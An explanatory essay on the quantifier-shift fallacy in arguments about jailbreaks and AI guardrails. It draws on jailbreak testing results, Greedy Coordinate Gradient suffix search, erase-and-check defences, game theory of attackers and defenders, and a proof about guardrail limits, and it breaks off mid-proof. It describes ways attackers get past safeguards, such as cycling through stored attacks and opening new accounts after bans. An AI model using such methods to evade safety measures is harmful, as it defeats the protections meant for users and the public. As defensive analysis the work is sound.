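# Quantifier-shift fallacies in arguments about jailbreaks, safeguards and AI risk

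## How does "every safeguard can be broken" differ from "one attack breaks them all"?

A quantifier-shift fallacy is the mistake of inferring "there is a single y for every x" from "for every x there is a y". For example, everyone has a mother, but it doesn't follow that one woman is everyone's mother. The mistake is easy to make in arguments about AI security, because much of the evidence shows that every system a given team tested fell to some attack, while the conclusion people want to draw is often that one attack breaks them all.

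Companies that build AI models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon. Many also add classifiers, which are separate programs that flag or block user inputs or model outputs that look harmful, and some monitor accounts for signs of misuse. A *safeguard* can be any one of these measures or a whole system that contains several of them. A *jailbreak* is an input or technique that gets a system past its safeguards. An *attack* is whatever the attacker uses, whether a fixed text, a reusable template for different requests, or a search procedure that keeps producing new texts until one works.

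In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about two years of work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that his team had jailbroken every model it had tried to test. One model took about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, while a model released six months later took more than seven hours. Davies attributed the improvement more to the companies' deliberate investment in classifiers and extra training than to the models getting smarter.

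### The weaker claim and the stronger claim

Words such as "every" and "some" are quantifiers, which specify how many things a statement is about. Logicians write ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is at least one". If B(a,s) means "attack *a* breaks safeguard *s*", then "every safeguard can be broken" and "one attack breaks them all" differ only in the order of their quantifiers.

- The **weaker claim**, ∀s ∃a B(a,s): for every safeguard there is some attack that breaks it, possibly a different attack each time.
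- The **stronger claim**, ∃a ∀s B(a,s): there is one attack that breaks every safeguard.

Under the weaker claim, "every safeguard can be broken", the attacker chooses an attack after learning what the safeguard is, so the attack may differ from one safeguard to the next. The stronger claim, "one attack breaks them all", requires the attacker to choose a single attack beforehand that works against every safeguard.

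The stronger claim, that one attack breaks every safeguard, implies the weaker one, that every safeguard can be broken. *Quantifier-Shift Fallacy*, from Fallacy Files, gives a short general proof that applies directly here. Suppose an attack *k* breaks every safeguard. Then every safeguard has at least one attack that breaks it, namely *k*, so the weaker claim holds.

Inferring the stronger claim from the weaker one is the *pessimistic shift*, and it is invalid. Fallacy Files suggests that people fall for it partly because it differs from the valid inference only in direction. The standard way to refute a pattern of inference is to find a case of it with true premises and a false conclusion. Smith's *The counterexample method* applies this to the step from "all philosophers are logicians" to "all logicians are philosophers", which has the same pattern as the step from "all women are human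 beings" to "all human beings are women". The example of mothers is a counterexample to the quantifier shift, and so are the whole numbers, since every number has a larger one but there is no largest.

A sceptic might object that attacks and safeguards are not much like mothers or numbers, so the following counterexample uses three attacks, each a fixed text, and three safeguards, each protecting a separate system.

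| | Safeguard 1 | Safeguard 2 | Safeguard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack 1** | breaks it | fails | fails |
| **Attack 2** | fails | breaks it | fails |
| **Attack 3** | fails | fails | breaks it |

Each column has a "breaks it" somewhere, so every safeguard falls to some attack, and the weaker claim is true. No row has "breaks it" in all three entries, so no single attack breaks every safeguard, and the stronger claim is false. The pessimistic shift therefore has a true premise and a false conclusion here, which is enough to refute it. Two attacks and two safeguards would also have been enough. SoftOption's logic exercise *Exercise 3 — Two quantifiers* (2026) uses a loop of the same shape, in which *a* causes *c*, *c* causes *b* and *b* causes *a*, so everything has a cause but nothing causes everything.

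The stronger claim may still be true of real systems, whose safeguards may resemble each other far more than the three in the table do. But deriving it from the weaker claim requires an extra premise, such as a weakness that all the safeguards share, and somebody has to defend that premise. A longer list of broken safeguards is not enough, because a table of a thousand safeguards and a thousand attacks could show every safeguard broken and still contain no attack that breaks more than one.

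Davies's statement "We have jailbroken every model we tried" is weaker than "every safeguard can be broken" because it covers only the models his team tested. It also leaves open whether one attack would have worked on all of them. His timings suggest that at least one attack would not have. A public attack broke the earlier model in ten minutes, and the team presumably would not have needed seven hours for the later model if that attack had worked there too.

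### The optimistic shift is the same mistake

Defenders commit the *optimistic shift* when they reason from "for each attack anyone has described, some safeguard stops it" to "a single safeguard stops them all." This inference has the same logical form as the pessimistic shift, although people who commit one are usually arguing against people who commit the other.

The derivation uses two elementary rules. Any statement "if P then Q" is equivalent to its contrapositive, "if not Q then not P". And a "not" that moves past a quantifier flips it, so that "not every" becomes "some are not" and "there is none that" becomes "every one fails to". Start with the pessimistic shift written as a conditional:

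if ∀s ∃a B(a,s), then ∃a ∀s B(a,s).

Its contrapositive begins with the denial of the stronger claim. If no attack breaks every safeguard, then each attack fails against at least one safeguard: ∀a ∃s ¬B(a,s), where ¬ means "not". The contrapositive ends with the denial of the weaker claim. If it is not the case that every safeguard has an attack that breaks it, then at least one safeguard holds against all attacks: ∃s ∀a ¬B(a,s). Put together:

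if ∀a ∃s ¬B(a,s), then ∃s ∀a ¬B(a,s).

In words, if for every attack there is some safeguard that stops it, then some safeguard stops every attack. This is the optimistic shift, and it follows from the pessimistic shift alone. So nobody can consistently accept one as valid and reject the other. Someone who immediately sees the error in "we have an answer to each known attack, so our system is secure" but misses it in "every system so far has fallen, so one attack will open them all" is probably judging the arguments by their conclusions.

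The table is a counterexample to both. Safeguard 2 stops attack 1, safeguard 3 stops attack 2 and safeguard 1 stops attack 3, so for every attack there is a safeguard that stops it. But no safeguard stops every attack, since no column has "fails" in every row. Both camps' weak claims are therefore true, and their strong claims are false.

The two optimistic claims also correspond to two standards for a defence. In *The Jailbreak Arms Race (And Why Defense Keeps Losing)*, the blogger jeybird248 complains that critics in effect demand something close to a universal solution and tear apart anything short of it. A universal solution would have to satisfy ∃s ∀a ¬B(a,s). The post considers stacking several defences instead, each covering a different kind of attack. The defences in the stack need only satisfy ∀a ∃s ¬B(a,s).

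Because a whole system counts as a safeguard, combining safeguards can change which claims are true. Suppose an engineer puts the table's three safeguards in a row in front of a single model, so that an attack has to get past all of them, and each behaves as it did alone. None of the three attacks now gets through. The stack is a fourth safeguard, and its column has "fails" in every row. The strong optimistic claim is now true and the weaker pessimistic claim is false, because no listed attack breaks the stack. The optimistic shift is still invalid, because the new column depends on an assumption about how the parts behave together and on a list of only three attacks. An attacker who could combine the three texts into one that still worked against each part would add a row that could not be predicted from the original table.

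### What a "universal" attack is universal over

So far B has related only an attack and a system. But how hard a model is to jailbreak also depends on what the attacker asks for, and the difference can be large. Davies reported that his team took something like five hours to jailbreak a model for a narrow category of biological misuse, and about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model for other harmful categories. Let *r* stand for a harmful request, and write B(a,s,r) for "attack *a* gets system *s* to help with request *r*". "A universal attack" then has at least three readings.

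| Reading | In symbols | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| One attack for all requests on one system | ∃a ∀r B(a,s,r) | the system *s* |
| One attack for one request on all systems | ∃a ∀s B(a,s,r) | the request *r* |
| One attack for all requests on all systems | ∃a ∀s ∀r B(a,s,r) | nothing |

All of these readings are in use, or close to it. Davies uses "universal jailbreak" to mean something like a recipe that lets a user consistently get accurate, harmful information out of a model over the many exchanges that a harmful project would take. That is the first reading, or an approximation to it, since no tester tries every request and each sets some threshold for how many must succeed. The security vendor PointGuard AI uses the term more broadly. Its glossary entry *Universal Jailbreak* lists effectiveness across several families of models and the ability to get past safety measures in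 many categories of forbidden topic among the traits of such a jailbreak. That is close to the third reading, with "many" in place of "all". An attack that works on a model other than the one on which it was found is said to *transfer*, and it is useful to distinguish this property from breadth over requests.

The third reading implies each of the others, but the first and second together do not imply the third, even when each holds as widely as it can. Suppose there are two systems, A and B, and two requests, 1 and 2. One attack gets both requests through on A but neither on B, and another gets both through on B but neither on A. A third attack gets request 1 through on both systems but never request 2, and a fourth gets request 2 through on both systems but never request 1. Each system then has an attack that gets both requests through, and each request has an attack that works on both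 systems, but no single attack gets both requests through on both systems.

This allows a less obvious form of the pessimistic shift. Suppose testers find a universal jailbreak, in the first sense, for every system they look at. They have established ∀s ∃a ∀r B(a,s,r) for those systems and the requests they tried. This is much worse for defenders than the original weaker claim, because a single attack on each system works for a broad range of requests. But "for every system" still comes before "there is an attack", so the attack may differ from one system to the next. The headline "universal jailbreaks found in all leading models" would be accurate, but many readers will take it to mean that one jailbreak works on all leading models.

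### How English hides the order

Logical symbols show the order of the quantifiers, but English sentences often don't. Partee (2013), in *On the history of the question of whether natural language is "illogical"*, recounts that before the late 1960s most linguists and philosophers agreed that the syntax of sentences differed considerably from their logical form. The logician Richard Montague disagreed, holding that natural languages have a systematic semantic structure that only a rich enough logic brings out. On either view, the sentence "some attack breaks every safeguard" is ambiguous. It puts "some" first, as the stronger claim does, yet a speaker can use it to mean only that for every safeguard there is an attack that breaks it. Fallacy Files classes the quantifier shift as a formal fallacy with an informal side because this kind of ambiguity in ordinary language conceals the step from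 the weaker claim to the stronger one.

The sentence "there is always a prompt that gets through" is ambiguous. "Always" might refer to systems, versions of one system, or occasions. The sentence can mean that whatever system a developer releases, somebody will find a prompt that gets through, or that one particular prompt always gets through. A speaker can defend the first, more cautious reading when challenged and rely on the second when drawing conclusions, quite possibly without noticing.

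"The attacker has to succeed only once" is true of a single system. A system *s* is secure only if it stops every attack, ∀a ¬B(a,s), while an attacker needs just one that works, ∃a B(a,s). Each of these conditions is the negation of the other, so the asymmetry is real. But the claim concerns only one system, so it contains no quantifier over safeguards. The mistake is to read "once" as meaning that one success defeats every system. An attacker who succeeds once against each of ten systems may have needed ten different attacks and ten separate efforts.

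"Every safeguard can be broken" doesn't mention an attack, so it leaves open whether the same attack breaks every safeguard. "Can" is also ambiguous, since it might refer to attacks that somebody already has or to attacks that could exist in principle. With any of these sentences, it helps to ask whether the attack is the same each time and whether anyone has it.

### The history of the fallacy

Traditional Aristotelian logic was poorly suited to diagnosing the error because its standard sentence forms ("all A are B", "some A are B") have room for only one quantifier each. A statement with both "every" and "some" had to put one of them inside a term. Gottlob Frege's notation of 1879 was the first to handle several quantifiers in one statement. The British philosopher Peter Geach published "History of a fallacy" in 1958, in a journal that Philosophie.ch lists as the *Journal of the Philosophical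 Association* of Bombay. According to Fallacy Files, the way he uses the fallacy's name there suggests that he may have coined it. The name does not seem to have spread into writing about jailbreaks.

Textbooks often use famous philosophers to illustrate the fallacy. In one, quoted in a blog post by the philosopher Feser (2011), Harry Gensler accuses Aristotle, Aquinas and Locke of committing it. The charge against Aristotle is the best known and is still disputed. The *Nicomachean Ethics* opens with the remark that every action and pursuit "is thought to aim at some good", then moves directly to "the good" at which all things aim. Reeve, in a note to his translation, writes that Aristotle "apparently commits" the fallacy here, and compares it to inferring, from the fact that each boy loves a girl, that there is a girl all boys love. This example is why it is also called the boy-and-girl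 fallacy. Green (2015), in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, defends the opening sentence by arguing that "the good" need not refer to any one good thing. It can mean goodness in general, just as "colour" covers red and blue without being another colour.

Most of the argument has been about a slightly later sentence. In the translation in *Nichomachaean Ethics, excerpts*, Aristotle says roughly that if we desire some end for its own sake and everything else for the sake of that end, and if we do not choose everything for the sake of something else (for then the process would go on to infinity), this end must be the chief good. Hostile readers take the remark about infinity as an attempt to prove that the single end exists. Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), criticised what she called the Aristotelian proof of a final end. As Green reports her objection, Aristotle goes from the premise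 that every chain of means and ends must stop somewhere to the conclusion that there is somewhere that all chains stop, which would be a plain quantifier shift.

Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, builds on an earlier paper by Michael Wedin and reads the sentence literally, as stating two separate conditions. The first is that there is a *universal* end, one for the sake of which we pursue every end. The second is that there is a *non-instrumental* end, one that we do not pursue for the sake of anything else. Neither condition implies the other, but together they imply that there is exactly one universal end and that it is also the only non-instrumental end. If *u* is a universal end, we pursue every other end for the sake of *u*, so every other end is instrumental. Since some end is not instrumental, that end must be *u*. There cannot be a second universal end, because we would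 then pursue *u* for its sake, and *u* would be instrumental. This single end could reasonably be called the chief good, and the argument reaches this conclusion without swapping any quantifiers.

The wording supports this reading, since the sentence has "if" and "and if" where the hostile reading needs "because". This reading also answers the best argument for the hostile one, made by the scholar J. L. Ackrill, that the second condition would otherwise serve no purpose. Even on this reading, Vranas points out, the remark about infinity fails to establish a non-instrumental end, because a finite chain of purposes could run in a circle, with *a* for the sake of *b*, *b* for the sake of *c* and *c* for the sake of *a*. Green replies that Aristotle would count such a circle as endless and so as already excluded. A later paper, *Revisiting the Boy-and-Girl Fallacy at Nicomachean Ethics I 2* (2021),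 also argues that Aristotle did not commit the fallacy, based partly on how one manuscript words the conclusion.

Vranas also finds the beginnings of an independent argument for the single end in the surrounding text. Some pursuits serve others, as bridle-making serves riding and riding serves strategy, and Aristotle goes on to claim that politics directs them all. If every chain of pursuits leads up to one ruling pursuit with a single end of its own, it follows that we do everything for the sake of that end. This argument depends on the claim about politics, so a critic of the conclusion would have to dispute that claim.

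## When does the stronger claim follow from the weaker one?

An argument needs an extra premise to get from the weaker claim to the stronger one. That premise might concern how many tries an attacker gets, what counts as an attack, whether the attacker or the defender chooses last, or a flaw that all the safeguards share. Each of these makes some version of the stronger claim follow, but the versions differ a lot, and some are much less alarming than "one attack breaks them all" sounds.

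### Trying every attack in turn

Suppose the weaker claim is true of a finite list of safeguards, s₁ to sₙ, so that attack a₁ breaks s₁, a₂ breaks s₂ and so on. Suppose also that failed attempts don't get the attacker banned, alert anyone or take much time. Then the plan "try a₁, then a₂, and carry on to aₙ" breaks every safeguard on the list, because an attacker who faces sₖ succeeds by attempt k at the latest. If the whole plan counts as one attack, the stronger claim is true. The plan would break all three safeguards in the previous section's table, even though each attack there breaks only one.

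The attacker doesn't need to know which safeguard is in place, but does need to recognise success. Someone who asks for help with a difficult laboratory task won't know when to stop trying if they can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

Old attacks are therefore worth keeping. *Machine vs Machine* (2017) describes a repeated contest over adversarial examples, which are inputs (usually images) altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. In each round, the researchers generated new adversarial examples and then retrained the classifier on them. An attack could be very effective against the classifier trained just before it but not against earlier ones. An attacker therefore couldn't rely on the newest attack alone, but one who had kept them all could have tried each in turn against a classifier from any round.

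An attacker with only one try might want to combine several attacks in one input. That works if the attacks don't interfere with each other. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives a constructed example, in which two models were trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s after an artificial clue was added to the images. Two of the centre pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model can't use this clue because it only adds up weighted pixel values. A quadratic model can also multiply pairs of pixels, so it can tell the digits apart from the clue alone. A small, ordinary adversarial perturbation fooled the linear model, and a small change to the signs of the two centre pixels fooled the quadratic one. Neither change worked on the other model, so fooling both at once required combining them. Combining jailbreaks may be impossible, because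 if one works only in a very short prompt and another only in a very long one, no single prompt can make both work.

The argument from trying each attack in turn also works only if the list of safeguards is finite. Suppose safeguard *n* blocks every prompt of up to *n* tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) and lets longer prompts through. A prompt of *n* + 1 tokens gets past safeguard *n*, so the weaker claim is true. But safeguard *L* blocks any prompt of *L* tokens, so no single prompt gets past every safeguard. No finite list of prompts is enough either, because the safeguard that blocks the longest prompt on the list also blocks the rest. An attacker who kept sending longer prompts would eventually get past any given safeguard, but no number of tries fixed in advance would be enough for every safeguard.

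*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a real defence with a similar structure. The method, erase-and-check, runs a filter for harmful text on the prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to *d* tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. Suppose the filter would flag a harmful request on its own, and an attacker disguises the request by adding a suffix of at most *d* tokens. One of the shortened versions is then the original request, so the method blocks the prompt. This holds for every suffix up to the limit, including ones nobody has thought of yet. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter and a limit of 20 tokens, the method certifiably detected 92% of the harmful test prompts and let 97% of the harmless ones through.

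The guarantee doesn't cover a suffix of *d* + 1 tokens, although the attack may still fail. The defender can raise *d*, but must then check more versions of each prompt. For suffixes, the number of versions grows in proportion to *d*. If the attacker can scatter the extra tokens anywhere in a prompt of *n* tokens, it grows roughly as *n* to the power *d*, which soon becomes too many to check. Attackers are also limited, because real systems cap prompt length. In the prompt-length example, a cap of *N* tokens would make safeguard *N* unbeatable and the weaker claim false, but safeguard *N* would have no practical use because it would also block every harmless prompt.

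### Texts, templates and procedures

An attack can be a fixed text, a template or a procedure. A *fixed text* is the same string of characters every time an attacker pastes it into a chat window. A *template* has a slot for the request, so the text changes with what the attacker wants. With a *procedure*, such as "try each attack in turn", the attacker can use the system's responses to decide what to send next, so the text that finally works can also depend on the system. As before, B(a,s,r) means that attack *a* gets system *s* to help with request *r*.

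| The attack is | What the text can vary with | Condition for breaking everything |
|---|---|---|
| a fixed text *x* | nothing | ∀s ∀r B(x,s,r) |
| a template *t* | the request | ∀s ∀r B(t(r),s,r) |
| a procedure *f* | the request and the system | ∀s ∀r B(f(s,r),s,r) |

People who say that a jailbreak works for many requests usually mean a template into which each request is inserted, because a fixed text would have to work for every request without containing any of them. For a given request, a template still sends the same words to every system.

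Procedures are different, because for them the stronger claim follows from the weaker one automatically. Leaving requests aside, these two statements are equivalent:

∀s ∃a B(a,s)  and  ∃f ∀s B(f(s),s).

The first is the weaker claim. The second is that some function *f* assigns each safeguard an attack that breaks it. If such a function exists, then each safeguard *s* is broken by the attack f(s). Conversely, if each safeguard has at least one attack that breaks it, we can pick one for each and let *f* map each safeguard to the attack picked for it. Logicians call *f* a Skolem function, after Thoralf Skolem.

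The second statement begins with "there is", as the stronger claim does, but the phrase refers to a rule for choosing attacks, which may give a different attack for each safeguard. Anyone who calls *f* "an attack" can therefore announce that one attack breaks every safeguard while knowing only the weaker claim. In the three-by-three table, *f* is the rule that assigns attack 1 to safeguard 1, attack 2 to safeguard 2 and attack 3 to safeguard 3.

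Picking one attack for every safeguard generally requires the axiom of choice when there are infinitely many safeguards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiom of Choice* gives one version of the axiom as "every relation contains a function having the same domain". For finitely many safeguards, ordinary set theory proves the same thing by induction. The axiom isn't needed for jailbreak texts, even with infinitely many safeguards, because every text is a finite string. One can list all texts by length and then alphabetically, and let *f*(*s*) be the first on the list that breaks *s*.

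The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that critics of the axiom of choice, such as Borel and Lebesgue, objected that it asserts that a choice function exists without indicating how to define one. Attackers face a more practical version of this problem, because *f* is useless to anyone who can't feasibly compute it. Going through the list in order would compute *f*, but this is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens.

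Yet attackers do find working sequences of that length. Kumar and colleagues describe Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method by Zou and colleagues that automatically produces suffixes only 20 tokens long. It searches a tiny part of the list, using the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. The choice of method doesn't affect whether *f* exists, only how much work the search takes. A defender who makes the search take a hundred times as much work has therefore achieved something, even if the weaker claim remains true. Davies's timings can be read this way, with his team as in effect one procedure that kept working but took longer.

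A procedure also needs information about the system. Greedy Coordinate Gradient needs access to some model's internals. An attacker with only a chat window must learn from the system's responses, and each message gives the company another chance to notice. The claim that one procedure breaks every system is therefore incomplete unless it includes what access the procedure has and how many messages it may send.

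The distinction affects how defenders can respond once they discover an attack. A developer who learns of a fixed text can block it, and can block a template in a similar way, though with more difficulty. But blocking one output of a search procedure leaves the attacker free to run the search again. For this reason, a claim about procedures is in one respect more worrying than a claim about texts, even though it is easier to establish.

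### Who chooses second

The attacker chooses second in the weaker claim and first in the stronger one, and game theory gives a way of measuring how much this order matters. Let p(a,s) be the probability that attack *a* gets past safeguard *s*. The attacker wants it high and the defender wants it low. Then

max over *a* of (min over *s* of p(a,s)) ≤ min over *s* of (max over *a* of p(a,s)).

On the left, the attacker chooses an attack first and the defender responds with the best safeguard against it. On the right, the defender chooses first and the attacker responds. For any attack *a* and safeguard *s*, the lowest value of p for *a* across all safeguards is at most p(a,s), which is at most the highest value of p against *s* across all attacks. Since this is true of every pair, the highest value on the left can't exceed the lowest value on the right, so choosing second never hurts and often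 helps.

If every attack either always works or never does, the left side is 1 exactly when the stronger claim is true, and the right side is 1 exactly when the weaker claim is true. The inequality then restates that the stronger claim implies the weaker one. In the three-by-three table, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1, which is the largest possible gap.

It isn't always obvious who chooses second in practice. *SoK* (2024), a survey of adversarial examples, credits Gilmer and colleagues with including the order of play, and whether the game repeats, in the description of a security problem. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) models jailbreaking as a game in which the defender leads and the attacker follows, because the attacker sees each response before writing the next prompt. That seems right for a single conversation, but over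 months the developer also gets turns. Once somebody has published a jailbreak text, that text is fixed, and the developer can change the next version of the system in response, so for that version the developer chooses second.

Secrecy can reduce the advantage of moving second, and a random choice stays secret even from an opponent who knows your plans. An attacker who picks one of the table's three attacks at random succeeds with probability 1/3 whichever safeguard is in place. If the defender picks a safeguard at random, every attack also succeeds with probability 1/3. Neither side can do better against an opponent who randomises this way, so the gap between 0 and 1 closes at 1/3. John von Neumann proved in his 1928 minimax theorem that such a gap always closes when each side has finitely many options, both may randomise, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

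The theorem makes one quantifier shift valid. Suppose that for every way of randomising among the safeguards, some attack succeeds with probability at least *v*. Then there is a single way of randomising among the attacks that succeeds with probability at least *v* against every safeguard. But this premise is stronger than the weaker claim, because the attacker must choose an attack without knowing which safeguard will be drawn. In the table, the attacker can be certain of beating any safeguard known in advance, but can't do better than 1/3 against an even mixture. If all we know about *n* safeguards is that each has an attack that breaks it, the highest success probability we can guarantee an attacker who randomises is 1/*n* per try, or 0.1% for a thousand safeguards.

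*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two classifiers. For half of the data points, the attacker can fool the first classifier by shifting them left and the second by shifting them right. The attacker can make either classifier get the other half wrong. The error rate under attack is therefore 100% against either classifier alone. If the defender tosses a coin to choose between them, every attack on the first half of the data fails half the time, and the error rate falls to 75%. If the attacker always shifts right, the defender can use the first classifier and reduce the error rate to 50%. If the attacker also tosses a coin, the rate stays at 75% and neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

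Meunier and colleagues also prove that the two orders of play have equal values in a game with infinitely many possible attacks, as long as both sides may randomise. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) continues this line of work, also with randomised strategies on both sides. The proof by Meunier and colleagues relies on the attacker being able to move each input only a limited distance. Without some such limit, randomising may achieve nothing. In the prompt-length example, whoever chooses second wins almost every time, whatever distribution the first player uses. The defender can pick an *n* so large that the chance of a longer prompt is below 1%, and an attacker who chooses second can pick a length that exceeds *n* with more than 99% probability.

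### Repeated tries and bans

An attacker who picks at random from the table has only a 1/3 chance of success on each try. If failures have no consequences, though, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or 98.3%. If the safeguard stays the same, going through the attacks in order is better, since it takes at most three tries. If the defender draws a new safeguard at random for each try, success within three tries is no longer certain. Its probability is 70.4%, rising to 98.3% within ten tries, so this kind of randomising does little more than delay the attacker.

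Bans have a larger effect. Suppose that every failure carries a 50% chance of a permanent ban, and let *P* be the probability that a random attacker ever succeeds. The first try succeeds with probability 1/3. It fails without a ban with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, which puts the attacker back at the start. So P = 1/3 + P/3, and P = 1/2, which means that even an attacker who never gives up voluntarily succeeds only half the time. Trying the attacks in a random order, without repeats, against a safeguard that stays the same raises this only to 58.3%.

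The attacker's overall chance of success depends mostly on how the chance of a ban compares with the chance of success on each try. If each try succeeds 1% of the time, a 50% chance of a ban after each failure limits the overall chance to about 2%, while a 1% chance of a ban leaves it at about 50%. The calculation also assumes that a ban is permanent. In the original case, an attacker who can open five accounts, one after another, succeeds with probability 96.9%.

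Repeated attempts also weaken a safety guarantee that holds only on average. *MAGIC* (2026), a paper on training an attacking model and a defending model against each other, compares two theorems about what holds once training reaches an equilibrium. The earlier theorem, by Liu and colleagues (2025), concerns a game in which both players move at once, and guarantees that the defender's responses to any prompt are safe on average. The theorem in *MAGIC* concerns a game in which the players move in sequence, and guarantees that every response the defender might produce is safe. If one response in a hundred to a prompt is harmful, the average can still look acceptable, but somebody who sent that prompt 300 times would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful response. Both theorems have the form of the strong optimistic claim, that one defender is safe against every prompt, but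 both assume that training reaches an equilibrium, which a developer would have to check.

### A weakness that all the safeguards share

The step from "every system has fallen" to "one attack will open them all" is valid if every safeguard has the same flaw and one attack breaks anything with that flaw. People who take this step most often seem to be assuming a shared flaw. For example, if ten apps pass their users' messages to the same language model and add no filters of their own, a text that jailbreaks the model will probably jailbreak all ten.

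Safeguards can all have the same kind of exploitable flaw without meeting the second condition. All the locks on a street may be vulnerable because they share a design, while each key still opens only one door. An argument that goes from "all these models have the same kind of flaw" to "one prompt exploits it in all of them" repeats the pessimistic shift in its extra premise.

Both conditions hold for some image classifiers. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, the researchers averaged all the 3s in a set of handwritten digits, averaged all the 7s, and shifted each image a fixed distance in the direction from its own digit's average to the other's. They computed this shift from the data alone, without looking at any model. It cut the accuracy of a linear model from 98.2% to 39% and that of a quadratic model from 99.3% to 51%. They found that any linear or quadratic model that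 is accurate on this task has to rely partly on the difference between the two averages, and they proved that the shift must then make it misclassify some inputs, so all accurate models of these types share the weakness. A convolutional network, which processes an image in small overlapping patches, didn't meet the conditions of the proof, and it still classified 76% of the shifted images correctly.

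A more general explanation is that models learn patterns in the data that are useful for prediction but easy to disturb. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites this as a reason why attacks transfer between models of different designs. The explanation does not cover every case, since two models trained on the same images of artificial 3s and 7s, described earlier, relied on different patterns and each resisted the other's attack. The survey also cites Liu and colleagues (2017), who reported that images that make several models err are easy to find, but that images designed to produce one particular wrong label rarely produce the same label on another model. A jailbreak is arguably closer to the second case, because the attacker wants a particular harmful answer, not just a strange one.

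Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, treat attacks on a whole class of models formally. Their attacker can neither see the target model nor send it any queries, and knows only what class of models it belongs to, along with some data similar to what it was trained on. The attacker trains a generator, a network that produces slightly altered images, against a representative classifier that is learning at the same time to label those images correctly. In symbols, the generator *g* maximises the loss that remains after the best classifier *h* in the class *H* has adapted to it:

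max over *g* of (min over *h* in *H* of the expected loss of *h* on *g*'s images).

The attacker moves first here, as in the stronger claim. Bose and colleagues prove that the order of the max and the min makes no difference under certain conditions. The most demanding is that the class of classifiers is convex, meaning that averaging the outputs of any two members gives another member. Averaging serves the same purpose here as the coin toss did for Meunier and colleagues. Convexity holds for linear classifiers with fixed features and for the class of all possible classifiers. It fails for neural networks of a fixed design, though Bose and colleagues argue that these come close enough for the theory to be a useful guide.

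They describe the resulting generator as able to attack any classifier in the class, but the theorem guarantees only that no other generator does better against the classifier that is hardest to fool. If that classifier resists nearly every attack, even the best generator will achieve little against it. They also prove that the loss an attacker can force on the best classifier in a class never rises, and may fall, as the class gets larger. An attack's worst-case guarantee may therefore weaken as the attack has to cover more models.

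The experiments show that even the best attack can be weak. One image classifier had already been trained on adversarial examples. It mislabelled 12.9% of unaltered images, between 16.0% and 17.2% of images from the four rival attacks, and 21.6% of images from the generator, which was the strongest attack.

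## Does the 2026 proof about AI guardrails show that one prompt defeats them all?

The proof doesn't show that one prompt defeats all guardrails. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proved that for every set of guardrails, there is something it can't do. This order of quantifiers is weaker because that thing can differ from one set to another. The proof also doesn't establish that any prompt gets past the guardrails, because the thing they can't do is prove certain facts about the lengths of computer programs.

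In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem to the rules that AI companies use to block harmful prompts. Gödel showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. The journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026, and NIST announced it on 9 June.

### "Any policy"

In Vassilev's terms, a policy Π is an organisation's set of rules about which prompts to block. A checker C is a program that takes a statement T and a candidate proof *p*, and returns 1 only if T is true and *p* proves it. He also uses "checker" for guardrails in general, including safety classifiers and monitoring. His main result, Theorem 2, is that for any checker there is a truth that it can't verify, whatever proof anyone offers it:

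∀C ∃T ∀p C(T,p) ≠ 1.

The truth comes after the checker in this formula, so there may be a different truth for each checker. The weaker claim has the same order.

Right after the theorem, Vassilev concludes that there are adversarial prompts that "will evade any policy Π". Taken alone, this is ambiguous because "any" could mean "all of them", so that certain prompts evade every policy at once, or "whichever one you pick", so that the prompts may depend on the policy.

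The rest of the paper fits only the first meaning. Vassilev points out that the proof gives attackers no method for constructing a prompt against a given policy. He also writes that prompts effective against an old policy may not work against a new one, and recommends that defenders search for new adversarial prompts and update the policy to cover them. No update would help against a prompt that evaded every policy.

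The stronger reading is also false. For any prompt *x*, there is a policy that blocks *x* and nothing else. It is a terrible policy, but *x* doesn't evade it, so no prompt evades every policy.

Most of the public wording also keeps the weaker quantifier order. In the NIST announcement, for example, Vassilev says that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". His reference there to "some prompt that can potentially evade and defeat any defensive infrastructure" is easier to misread as the stronger claim. He also says that attackers soon reuse an exploit against another company's system if it "has the same weakness", which is the added premise needed for one exploit to work on several systems.

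Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) puts the guardrails before the prompt in both its headline and its text, which describes the proof as showing that for any finite set of guardrails, there is some prompt that breaks them. CADE's *NIST study questions limits of fixed AI safety guardrails* is more cautious and reports a study "suggesting" that fixed guardrails can't give complete protection. It describes attackers who keep devising new prompts, which is a search procedure, not a single fixed prompt. The press mostly got the quantifiers right, but it assumed without checking that the theorem is about prompts getting through at all.

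### How the proof works

Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's theorem, which concerns the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. This length is called the string's Kolmogorov complexity. A program of a few dozen characters can print the letter "a" a million times. But a program that prints a typical random string of a million characters can't be much shorter than the string, because it has to contain the string in some form.

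For a prompt *x* and a number *n*, let T be the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits". The proof shows that many such statements are true and that the checker can't verify any of them once *n* is large enough.

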